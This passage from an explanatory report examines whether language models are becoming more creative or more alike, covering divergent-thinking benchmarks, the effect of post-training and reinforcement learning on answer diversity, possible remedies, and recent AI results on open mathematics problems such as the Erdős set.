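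Both measures are now hard to interpret for the strongest models. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had reached that limit by May 2026. The index depends on benchmarks that still separate the best models, and fewer of them do as scores approach 100%.

### Creativity tests since 2023

No comparable index tracks creativity over time, so researchers have compared newer models with published results for older ones. For *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?*, Haase, Hanel and Pokutta (2025) gave 14 models the DAT and the AUT in February and March 2025. They found no evidence of improvement over the previous 18 to 24 months.

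On the DAT, GPT-4o averaged 77.3, lower than the 84.6 an earlier study reported for GPT-4 in 2023. GPT-4o wrote 100 lists, so chance is unlikely to explain the seven-point gap. But OpenAI released GPT-4o a year after GPT-4 as a faster and cheaper model, so its lower score doesn't show that the best models had got worse. Llama 3.3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok beta each averaged around the 82nd percentile of 8,907 people, while another study had put GPT-4 at the 83rd in 2023. The best models of each period therefore scored about the same.

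The wording of the prompt can affect scores more than two years of model development does. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged the 78th percentile when the prompt named the DAT, and the 49th when the prompt gave the same rules without naming the test. Any comparison between studies that used different prompts is therefore unreliable.

A rise in AUT originality is more plausible than "no evidence" suggests. On five objects that GPT-4 had also received in 2023, average originality went from 3.22 to 3.67. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059), but the published figures fit a comparison of only five averages from each test, one per object. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is about −0.02 to 0.92, so the data are consistent with anything from no change to a large improvement.

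Haase and colleagues also report that only 3 of 1,061 AUT responses reached the top 10% of human scores. Judging by the counts for each model, a "response" here appears to be a list of up to 100 uses. An average over so many ideas is rarely extreme, so a list could contain several excellent uses and still miss the top 10%. In the journal version, Haase and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to stop models from making things up may also have curbed looser associations, but they didn't test this.

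Newer models have passed the 2023 scores. Schapiro and colleagues measured 91.7 for GPT-5.4 on the DAT, about one human standard deviation above GPT-4's 84.6. That is a modest gain for three years, but the test leaves little room for higher scores, since even the program that looks up distant words averaged 94.1.

CreativityPrism seems to show a clearer rise, but most of it comes from comparing small models with large ones. Hou and colleagues plotted the scores of 17 models against their release dates, from December 2023 to April 2025, and the fitted lines for quality, novelty and diversity all slope upwards. However, the large commercial and DeepSeek models all came out in the later part of that period, while the other ten, which are smaller open models, span most of it. Among those ten, the published overall scores correlate with release month at only about 0.27, which is indistinguishable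 from zero in so small a group. Mixtral 8x7B, released in December 2023, scored 0.430, and a 24B model released by the same company in January 2025 scored 0.448. GPT-4.1, released three months later, scored 0.641.

Newer models may also have an advantage on several of these scores, which are higher for text or solutions that differ from what already exists. Hou and colleagues note that a model trained on more recent material may produce such work more easily.

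### Distance between companies' models

Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, tested a much longer series of 68 models from 12 companies, released between March 2023 and July 2026. They gave each model the AUT for ten objects, with instructions to be as original as possible, and 100 open-ended requests that real users had sent to chatbots.

The researchers grouped the models into nine periods by release date. Within each period, they computed the cosine distance between the two answers to each prompt for every pair of models from different companies, and averaged over the prompts. They then fitted a straight line to these averages. To stop companies with many models from dominating, they repeated the calculation 1,000 times, each time using one randomly chosen model per company in each period. The slope was negative every time for both sets of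 prompts, meaning that answers from different companies' models became more similar over time.

| Prompts | Distance in the first period | Distance in the last period | Slope per period |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alternative uses | about 0.50 | below 0.40 | −0.0139 |
| User requests | about 0.34 | just above 0.32 | −0.0017 |

The distance on the AUT fell about eight times as fast as the distance on user requests. Over the eight steps between the first and last periods, the slopes add up to a drop of 0.11 on the AUT, more than a fifth of the starting distance, and 0.013 on user requests, about 4%. The figure for user requests is probably the better basis for headlines about converging chatbots, because few people give chatbots tasks like listing 20 uses of a brick.

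These slopes can't be compared directly with points per year on the Epoch index, because each period covers three months in which companies released models, and those months were further apart in 2023 than in 2026. The early periods also contain few models, so each of those models strongly affects the line.

### Does "more alike" mean "less creative"?

Patel and colleagues write that their results suggest models are becoming less creative on open-ended tasks. The distances alone don't support that, because they only compare the models' answers with one another and don't measure whether an idea is new or useful. Suppose one model used to suggest using a brick as a doorstop and another suggested using it as a paperweight, but both now suggest the same useful idea that nobody had thought of before. Both models would have become more creative, even though the distance between their answers had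 dropped to zero.

The study can show only that outputs became less diverse across models, and even this narrower conclusion is limited because the researchers collected just one answer per prompt from each model. Two models that each choose between the same two ideas with equal probability behave identically, yet their single answers differ half the time. If both later always give the same one of those ideas, the measured distance between them falls because each model has become less varied, not because the two have become more alike. Collecting repeated answers from each model would distinguish these explanations.

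The study also used only one set of embeddings and treated each complete list of alternative uses as a single text, so layout and length can affect the result. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) describes a pilot test in which Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 ranked as the most unusual model when measured with embeddings, because of its wordiness and formatting. When ERNIE had to answer in one word, its choices were rather conventional. If companies have gradually adopted the same list layout, embedding distances would fall even if the ideas stayed as different as before.

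High similarity is hard to interpret because answers to the same prompt share a topic. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found a median cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 even between pairs of answers that expressed clearly different ideas. Its prompts came from the same benchmark as Patel and colleagues' user requests, but it used different embeddings. The shared topic is less of a problem for a trend than for a single measurement, because the prompts stayed the same throughout. Still, a distance of 0.32 doesn't show how many different ideas the models had.

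Parikh's own method avoids embeddings. He asked 105 models for one-word answers to 96 prompts such as "Name a tree", eight times each, and checked how often other models gave the same word. A model's score is its average *surprisal*,

$$s = -\log_2 q$$

where $q$ is the share of the other models' answers that match, with a small correction for words that no other model used. An answer that makes up half of the others' answers scores 1 bit, and one that makes up a quarter scores 2 bits. A falling score means that a model has become more conventional.

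Across 58 models from six major developers, newer models tended to score slightly lower, with a rank correlation of −0.27. But the mix of flagship models and small, fast ones also changed over time, and when Parikh accounted for this, the correlation shrank to −0.12, which could easily be due to chance. The trend also differed between developers. OpenAI's scores fell from 2.06 bits for GPT-3.5 to 1.24 for GPT-6.1 Sol, and those of Gemini, Grok and Qwen fell too. Claude's fell to 1.00 with Opus 4.5, the lowest of all 105 models, and then rose to 1.67 with Opus 5 and 1.98 with Sonnet 5.5.

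Patel and colleagues did not separate flagship models from small ones, so a change in the mix of the two may explain part of their trend too. One-word answers also leave out nearly everything that makes a story or a plan creative. Still, Claude's reversal makes it hard to argue that each new generation of models must be more conventional than the last.

Studies of wording also disagree. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) found that models from 2025 wrote news text with less varied grammar and vocabulary than older models, while human news writing stayed stable. *Beyond "AI Language"* (2026) reports notably larger vocabularies for models from 2026 than for models from 2024. Differences in text length probably explain much of that increase, because longer texts have room for more distinct words.

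### How the scale shapes the curve

People can disagree about whether the same scores show progress slowing down. On ARC-AGI-2, o3 scored 3.0% (−3.48 in log-odds) in May 2025. Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6% (1.70) nine months later, in February 2026, and GPT-6 Astra scored 95.0% (2.94) seven months after that, in September 2026.

| Scale | May 2025 to February 2026 | February to September 2026 | Ratio |
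| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Percentage points gained per month | 9.1 | 1.5 | 6.1 |
| Log-odds gained per month | 0.58 | 0.18 | 3.2 |
| Monthly reduction in the error rate | 18% | 15% | 1.2 |

Progress slowed to a sixth of its earlier pace in percentage points, but it barely slowed when measured by the proportional fall in the share of puzzles that models got wrong. Some slowing in percentage points was inevitable, because a model that scores 84.6% can gain at most 15.4 more points.

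Log-odds are the best of these scales for comparing ARC-AGI-2 with the Epoch index, because the index is calculated on the assumption that log-odds rise in step with capability. The index rose at a fairly steady pace over this period, so if ARC-AGI-2 had followed general capability, its log-odds should have risen about equally fast in both stretches. They rose about three times as fast in the first stretch as in the second, which suggests that models improved at these puzzles faster than at most other tasks during 2025.

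That conclusion depends heavily on Gemini 3 Deep Think, which cost far more per task than most of its rivals. Replacing it with Claude Opus 4.6, which also came out in February 2026 and scored 68.8%, lowers the ratio in log-odds from 3.2 to 1.5. Abstract reasoning's lead then looks small, and three scores from three developers aren't enough to determine its size.

The choice of scale affects creativity scores too. GPT-4o's average DAT score was 77.3, 9% below GPT-4's 84.6. In percentiles, GPT-4 was at about the 83rd and GPT-4o at the 43rd, because so many people score between those two values. Haase and colleagues report mainly percentiles, which makes the decline look large.

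### The debate about sudden abilities

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues used the term *emergent abilities* for abilities that are absent in smaller models and appear abruptly in larger ones, such as multi-step reasoning. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts, Rylan Schaeffer and others replied in 2023 that the abruptness might only reflect how researchers score the answers.

Their argument is easiest to see with exact-match scoring. If an answer consists of $L$ tokens and a model gets each one right with probability $p$, it gets the whole answer right with probability $p^L$. If $L$ is 10 and $p$ rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9 as models grow, the score goes from 0.1% to 3% to 35%. Someone who sees only the score would think the ability appeared suddenly, although $p$ rose by the same amount at each step. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the extreme case, a pass mark,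 where a hidden score can rise smoothly but the result still jumps from fail to pass when that score crosses the mark.

Later work showed that scoring doesn't explain every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) replaced right-or-wrong marks on two exam benchmarks with the probability that a model gave to the correct choice. Performance still stayed flat until the model became good enough at predicting text, then rose quickly. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained models on addition from different random starting points, and their results still fell into separate clusters under a smooth measure of error.

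Some of the disagreement was about what counts as a jump. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes four hypothetical models of increasing size that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. One common index divides the total rise, 85 points, by the median step, 10 points, which gives 8.5. That is below the critics' threshold for emergence, though most people would call the last step a jump.

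The debate matters for abstract reasoning because ARC scores each grid as all or nothing. The vertical diamond puzzle described earlier requires filling in 32 cells. A solver that gets each cell right 90% of the time, independently, completes the grid in 3% of attempts. At 99% per cell, it succeeds 72% of the time. Real errors aren't independent, because a solver that misreads the rule gets many cells wrong at once. Even so, four years of scores near zero on ARC-AGI-1 don't prove that models made no progress towards solving the puzzles, and the sudden rise that followed may exaggerate how abruptly they improved.

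### Profiles that grade abilities separately

The AI Capability Indicators, published in 2025 by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), rate AI on nine separate five-level scales, where level 5 means fully matching human ability. Experts put the systems of late 2024 at level 3 for creativity and level 2 for problem solving. Each scale defines its levels differently, so the higher rating for creativity doesn't necessarily contradict the usual assumption that creativity is harder for machines than problem solving. The ratings also predate nearly all of the rise in ARC-AGI-2 scores.

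*A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, rates both GPT-4 and GPT-5, so it gives at least a rough rate of change. The total score rose from 27 to 57 out of 100, and on-the-spot reasoning made the large gain described earlier. Creativity has no category of its own. The closest is retrieval from long-term memory, which includes how fluently a model produces ideas and alternative solutions, and both models scored 4 on it. That score also depends partly on whether a model avoids making up facts, and producing many ideas is not the same as producing original ones. But this is one of the few places where the same researchers graded both kinds of ability in an older and a newer model, and of the two, only the reasoning score rose.

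## Why do models' answers become more alike as the models improve?

Answers can be alike in two ways. One model may repeat itself, which researchers call *mode collapse* because its answers collapse onto the most likely one, the mode. Different companies' models may also give similar answers, and Patel and colleagues found that this similarity has grown since 2023. The two problems need not have the same cause, since five models could each repeat a single answer and still give five different answers.

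### How much models repeat themselves and one another

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. The average cosine similarity between a model's answers to the same request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were almost as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" in advertising copy for a phone case, and two Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a self-help page.

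Schaeffer and colleagues reanalysed answers from the original study and found that 20% to 32% of pairs with clearly different ideas also had similarity scores above 0.8. In the original study, pairs of answers to the same prompt exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the repetition is real.

In the best-known example from *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues asked models for a metaphor about time and saw two groups of answers, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label 2,150 of the answers, and found a river in 90.2% of them and weaving in only 3.3%. The answers also included dozens of rarer images.

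People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so human answers might be concentrated too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some for comparison, but left the results out because they suspected that most of the crowd workers had used AI.

NoveltyBench reported in 2025 that the 20 models it tested gave less varied answers than human writers. The benchmark scores that Schapiro and colleagues compiled allow a rough comparison of successive releases. Llama's 70B model fell from 3.72 in version 3.1 to 2.87 in version 3.3, and Google's 27B Gemma fell from 3.77 to 2.26 between its second and third generations. Qwen's score rose from 3.09 for a 72B model to 3.89 for a later 235B one, so newer models are not always more repetitive.

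### Predicting likely text and sharing data

One explanation is that models are trained to predict the next word. Keon, Karim and colleagues (2025) argue in *Galton's Law of Mediocrity* that this training makes models favour common phrases and suppress rare ones.

But prediction alone doesn't reward a model for always choosing the commonest phrase. Suppose half of all writers compare time to a river, 30% to a thief and 20% to a weaver. If a model gives these images probabilities $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$, its average training loss is

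$$-(0.5 \ln q_1 + 0.3 \ln q_2 + 0.2 \ln q_3)$$

The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A model that always predicted "river" would have an infinite loss, because it would assign the other two images zero probability. A well-trained base model should therefore be about as varied as its training text, if the software draws words in proportion to their probabilities. Many studies, including *Artificial Hivemind*, use a setting called *top-p*, which discards the least likely words at each step and so removes some variety.

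Keon and colleagues asked models to shorten about a thousand advertising ideas in stages, and the metaphors and jokes disappeared before the product facts. This experiment doesn't isolate the effect of prediction either, because a person reducing an advertisement to one sentence would probably cut the joke too. Most of the researchers also work for the company that owns the collection of ideas.

Shared training data is a better explanation for similarity between companies' models. Developers draw on much the same internet text, and some of that text now comes from other models. Jiang and colleagues mention both possibilities but can't test them, because the companies don't disclose enough about their training. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) offers a hint of shared data, since it found "galaxy", "quasar" and "xylophone" among the 30 most frequent words on the DAT for models from each of the Llama,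 Phi and Qwen families.

### The same model before and after post-training

Comparing a base model with its post-trained version holds the original training data constant. Schapiro and colleagues compared five such pairs, collecting 40 ten-word DAT lists from each model, so each model could give up to 400 different words.

| Model | DAT score, base → tuned | Distinct words, base → tuned | Tuned model's favourite word (lists out of 40) |
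| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.0 → 84.0 | 341 → 13 | basket (40) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.0 → 87.6 | 331 → 236 | fjord (19) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 79.4 → 76.1 | 298 → 120 | ocean (33) |
| Mistral 7B | 77.2 → 81.2 | 351 → 15 | apple (40) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 65.5 → 77.9 | 159 → 99 | silence (35) |
| Average | 77.4 → 81.4 | 296 → 97 | |

Variety fell much more consistently than scores rose. The number of distinct words fell in all five pairs, while the score fell in one pair and Gemma alone accounts for more than half of the average gain. Llama 3.2 3B wrote almost the same ten words every time. The words that each model repeats differ from model to model, so post-training can make each model repetitive without making the models resemble one another.

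These models are small, and the base models needed a different prompt, written as a text to continue. But other research supports the same conclusion. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025), Peter West and Christopher Potts found that post-trained models were more predictable than base models. For instance, they chose 7 too often when asked for a random number.

The loss of diversity may come mainly from one stage of post-training. According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), a study by Liu found that training on example answers preserved diversity, but later training on preferences reduced it.

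### How a taste for typical text sharpens the odds

In that later stage, people compare or rate answers, and developers train the model to give the kind people prefer. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that raters favour familiar text even when it is no better than the alternative, a tendency they call *typicality bias*.

The argument can be made exact. Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the base model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The paper models the reward for an answer as

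$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x)$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's real quality, $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias, and $\epsilon(x)$ is the same for every answer to a prompt and drops out. Training maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base model, and $\beta$ sets the size of that penalty. The standard solution to this problem multiplies each base probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Since $e^{(\alpha/\beta) \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}}$ equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\alpha/\beta}$, the trained model's probabilities are

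$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1 + \alpha/\beta} \; e^{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}$$

Equally good answers have the same last factor, so it cancels when we compare them, leaving only the base probability raised to a power greater than 1.

Suppose the three metaphors for time are equally good and $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, so the power is 2. The probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04. Dividing by their sum, 0.38, gives about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. If $\alpha$ were four times $\beta$, the power would be 5 and the river metaphor's probability would be about 0.92.

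*Verbalized Sampling* tests for the bias with 6,874 pairs of answers that human raters had judged equally correct. The answer that was more typical according to a base model's likelihoods tended to be rated more helpful. The paper estimates $\alpha$ at 0.57 or 0.65, depending on the base model. These estimates may be too high, because typical text is often easier to read, which is a real advantage that correctness ratings don't measure. They are also based on likelihood per token, while the formula needs the likelihood of the whole answer, so one can't insert them into the formula to find the power.

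Training can reduce variety even without bias. If two answers start out equally likely, $\beta$ is 0.1 and one answer's true reward is just 0.2 higher, training makes that answer about 7.4 times as likely as the other ($e^2$). A slight preference that most people share can therefore crowd out an answer that a minority would have liked more.

Sharpening might also explain why AI-written stories reuse the same few words. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four models and found that 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words, including character names, places and professions. Yet these words appeared in only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories in the post-training data of OLMo 3, a model with public training data. The paper concludes that the words' frequency in the data can't explain why models use them so often.

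A simple calculation shows how a rare choice could come to appear in most stories. Suppose one name appears in 4% of stories and 960 other names appear in 0.1% each. Squaring the probabilities gives the first name 0.0016 and all the others together 0.00096. Rescaling them to add up to 1 puts the first name in 62.5% of stories, because it started out 40 times as common as any other name. Nobody has shown that this happened in the lighthouse stories.

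### Reinforcement learning and repeated attempts

Developers also train models on problems where a program checks the answer, so human taste plays no direct part. This training can still reduce variety. Suppose the model samples 32 solutions to a problem and training reinforces the correct ones. A valid method that the model uses 1% of the time will be missing from 72% of such batches ($0.99^{32}$). In those batches, if the common method succeeds, training makes it more likely and the rare method less likely, even though the rare method was not tried.

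A dispute about reasoning concerns the same effect. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in $k$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 5% of attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first in 90% of attempts but never solves the second. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 5% to 45%. With 100 attempts per problem, however, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model will solve only one.

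*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, a 2025 paper by Yang Yue and colleagues, compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the base models overtook them when both had many. The researchers concluded that the training mostly made the models better at finding solutions they could already produce.

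That conclusion is disputed. Nvidia's *ProRL* (2025) reported that longer training on more varied tasks let a model solve problems that its base model failed on every attempt. Counting final answers may also overstate base models' ability, since a model with hundreds of attempts can reach the right number by wrong reasoning. The early experiments show that reinforcement learning can narrow the set of problems a model solves, but not that it always does. *PRISM* (2026) still lists repeated solution patterns among the factors that limit the benefit of extra attempts.

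The effect may also depend on the model and the task. Deshpande, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards*, trained three Qwen3 models on the word game Codenames. The model receives target words and forbidden words, and gives a one-word clue that should lead another player only to the targets. The reward is the share of targets found, minus the share of forbidden words chosen, minus the share of guesses that aren't on the board. If a clue leads to three of four targets and one of five forbidden words, the reward is 3/4 − 1/5, or 0.55.

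The 1.7B and 4B models improved at reasoning but got worse on creativity benchmarks. The 8B model improved modestly on eight of ten creativity benchmarks and got slightly worse at reasoning. Training with a checkable reward can therefore raise creativity scores, but three models from one family are too few to establish that size made the difference.

### Remedies and their costs

Raising the sampling temperature can in theory reverse the sharpening. In the metaphor example, applying temperature 2 to whole answers would turn 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11 back into 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. But it would also take the square root of the quality factor $e^{r_{\text{true}}/\beta}$, making bad answers more common. In practice, software applies temperature to one token at a time, which can make the text incoherent.

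Schapiro and colleagues found little benefit in practice from raising the temperature. Going from 1 to 2 changed the number of distinct words from 98 to 99 in GPT-5.4's lists and from 131 to 124 in Claude Sonnet 4.6's. This may be partly because some commercial services limit or ignore the temperature setting.

Jiang and colleagues tried *min-p* sampling, which drops any word much less likely than the top candidate. Even at temperature 2, 61.2% of answer pairs had a similarity above 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues object that there was never good evidence that min-p increases diversity, so we can infer little about other methods from its failure.

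Rewording the prompt helped somewhat. One of the most effective versions told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. The most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that a language model could classify. The estimated number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance, and the share of unclassifiable answers roughly doubled. The researchers didn't measure whether the metaphors were good.

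Zhang and colleagues instead ask for several answers at once, with a prompt such as "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities". A model that tells the same joke in five separate conversations is unlikely to repeat it five times in one list. In creative writing, the method made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct requests did. *Verbalized Sampling* also reports that human ratings rose by 25.7%, that the method recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity, and that factual accuracy and safety did not decline. Quality drops if the list gets too long.

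Asking for probabilities may add little to asking for a list of answers. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with a plain request for all possible answers, using simple questions that have many valid answers. With up to 50 answers, GPT-4o covered 89.8% of the valid answers with the plain request and 84.3% when also asked for probabilities. A Llama 8B model covered 88.6% and 89.8%, respectively. People who want varied answers can therefore start by asking for a list.

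Changing the model itself is harder, and the gains vary. *CreativityNeuro* adjusts the weights that matter for divergent thinking. On longer answers, the adjustment reduced repetition within models by 2.4% to 5.5% and similarity between models by 3.3% to 6.3%. The method requires access to the weights, so only the developer can use it on a closed model.

Other methods change the training data or the reward. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes DivPO, which keeps good but rare answers when selecting training examples, and CrPO, which rewards novelty and surprise as well as usefulness.

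Search instead uses more computation to generate many candidates. The system discards near-duplicates, and a program or a person chooses among the rest. If a useful unusual idea turns up in 5% of attempts, there is a 92% chance that 50 attempts will produce it at least once. If sharpening has cut its probability to 0.1% per attempt, that chance is only 5%. Search also needs a reliable way to recognise a good idea, which is much easier when the output is a computer program than when it is a poem.

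### Does better have to mean less varied?

When a question has one best answer, some loss of variety is unavoidable and welcome as models improve. The probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, so a model that names the capital of France correctly more often must give wrong answers less often. Training that raises benchmark scores is designed to cause this shift.

The same trade-off isn't necessary among three equally good metaphors. A developer could add a bonus for rare answers, $-\delta \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}$, to the reward in the formula above. The power would then be $1 + (\alpha - \delta)/\beta$, and if $\delta$ equalled $\alpha$, the trained model would choose among equally good answers with the same odds as the base model. In practice, the bonus would also reward strange answers whenever the reward model overrated them, so the developer would still need a good measure of quality.

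Existing models also suggest that much of the loss is avoidable. Command R+ is post-trained, yet it has a high DAT score and a varied vocabulary. Claude's one-word answers became less conventional between Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 5.5, while the model improved in other ways. Developers have had little reason to aim for variety, because most benchmarks score one answer at a time.

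## Do AI results in mathematics and science show creativity?

Repetition matters less in research than in everyday chatbot use, because a proof that nobody had found before is new even if a model would write the same one fifty times. A proof must also be correct to be useful, however original it looks. Recent results in mathematics and science therefore come closer to the standard definition of creativity than a list of nouns does. However, they don't show where the new idea came from, and untested research ideas are easy to overrate.

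### Research ideas before and after the experiment

In the best-known study of research ideas, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si and colleagues recruited over 100 language technology researchers to write ideas and review others without knowing whether a person or a model had produced them. The AI system looked up relevant papers, generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. Reviewers rated its ideas as more novel than the human ones but slightly less feasible.

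That system is long out of date, but the follow-up study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), is still useful. In it, 43 expert researchers carried out randomly assigned ideas, some from people and some from a model, and reviewers scored the results. The table shows how much the average scores changed between the idea and the finished project, as summarised in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026).

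| Quality | AI ideas | Human ideas |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on effectiveness before they were carried out (6.00 to 4.83) but lower afterward (4.13 to 4.78). The final difference is not statistically significant when each idea counts once, so it is safer to conclude that the AI ideas lost their lead than that the human ideas were better. Reviewers had to guess whether an idea would work until they could see the results of the finished project. The novelty scores fell too, which is more surprising because carrying out an idea doesn't change how new it is. Perhaps reviewers noticed similarities to earlier work more easily once they could see the details.

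LiveIdeaBench, the ideation benchmark on which scores are only weakly related to general capability, gives a model a single keyword, much as Guilford's tests give a person the name of an object. Its preprint, *Evaluating LLMs' Divergent Thinking Capabilities for Scientific Idea Generation with Minimal Context* (2024), acknowledges that the benchmark tests only the production of ideas, not the expertise and validation that science also needs.

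Other researchers compare whole collections of ideas. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) finds that models' ideas concentrate on bridging and synthesising existing work and cover a narrower range than those in human papers. *IdeaTaste* (2026) tests how well groups of AI agents anticipate what human researchers go on to propose. The agents reached about 26% of the human level in matching the papers that researchers cite, and 18% in matching their ideas. The four models that may have seen the human papers during training matched fewer ideas (14% of the human level) than the two that couldn't have (26%).

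*IdeaTaste* also found that the agents' proposals fell further short in quality when they had no human counterpart. A proposal that matches no human idea can still be creative, and it might even be better than anything researchers came up with. But in this study, at least, most of the unmatched proposals don't look like overlooked breakthroughs.

### From hard problems to open ones

Mathematics has firmer standards, and AI scores on its hardest benchmarks have risen quickly. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very difficult problems whose authors know the answers. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved 13% of them in one run. By September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the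 48 problems in the earlier version, but a score that high also requires solving nearly all the others.

Solving a Tier 4 problem may take much ingenuity, but in Boden's terms the solution is at most new to the solver, because the problem's author had it first. Only work on open problems can show that a system has produced an idea that is new in history.

In an early claim of this kind, an OpenAI manager announced in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had instead found existing papers with solutions. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, explained that "open" there meant only that he didn't know of a solution.

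Bloom later helped build a stricter test. He chose 68 of the 652 Erdős problems still open in August 2026, including only those whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it. Under the rules Adamczewski and Bloom describe in *FrontierMath Erdős*, a model gets one attempt per problem, $300 of computation and 72 hours, with no internet access or human help. It has to write its proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

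GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and the other four models solved none. A full run cost about $20,000, or roughly $10,000 per solution. With bigger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved five at least once, at a total cost of more than $220,000. Because the models must write Lean code, the scores probably understate their mathematical ability. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) mentions an 18-page AI proof whose Lean version runs to 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a theorem that the paper could cite.

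One of the five solutions is short enough to sketch. In 1962 Erdős and Vera Sós conjectured that a network of $n$ points with more than $(k-2)n/2$ links must contain every tree on $k$ points, where a tree is a connected network without loops. For example, any network of 10 points and 11 links should contain every tree on four points.

Astra's proof puts the $n$ points in every possible order and counts, for each order, how many points are linked to the first one. If the network has $m$ links, the total is $2m(n-1)!$, because each of the $2m$ ends of links comes first in $(n-1)!$ orders. An inductive argument then shows that if some tree on $k$ points is missing, the total can be at most $(k-2)\,n!$. Dividing both by $2(n-1)!$ gives

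$$m \le \frac{(k-2)\,n}{2}$$

so a network with more links than this can't be missing any such tree. Adamczewski and Bloom call the proof "surprisingly short and elegant". It solved a problem that had been open for over sixty years, although Astra found it in only one of three attempts.

Astra's repeated attempts at the same problem sometimes produced different arguments. It proved problem 126, about the prime factors of sums, four times, and on a first look Adamczewski and Bloom count three different arguments. Its six disproofs of problem 74 also use three different arguments. Astra belongs to the same generation of chatbots that give nearly the same one-word answers over and over, so a model that gives narrow answers to casual requests may still find several routes to a hard proof.

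### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company had posed about 4,000 problems and left out solutions it considered minor. Because of these omissions, and because a group can answer several problems, the ratio of about nine published groups per 100 problems isn't a success rate.

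OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error, and Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that it revised 14 others. At the end of November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects errors, possibly serious, in some of the proofs without Lean versions. He wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve as well.

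At least part of the release has done well on an independent list of problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) counts 17 of Bloom's 68 problems as solved by 29 October, many of them through OpenAI's release. This count has no fixed budget, so it isn't comparable with Astra's two, but Bloom picked the problems before anyone knew which ones a model could solve.

A Lean proof doesn't guarantee that the accompanying paper contains the same argument, or that the argument is new. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid motion. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his team found that the solution's Lean code doesn't correspond to the written paper, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports. Hansen believes the code does contain a valid solution, and OpenAI says its models may have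 produced two different proofs. If so, any assessment of the solution's originality has to specify which proof it is about.

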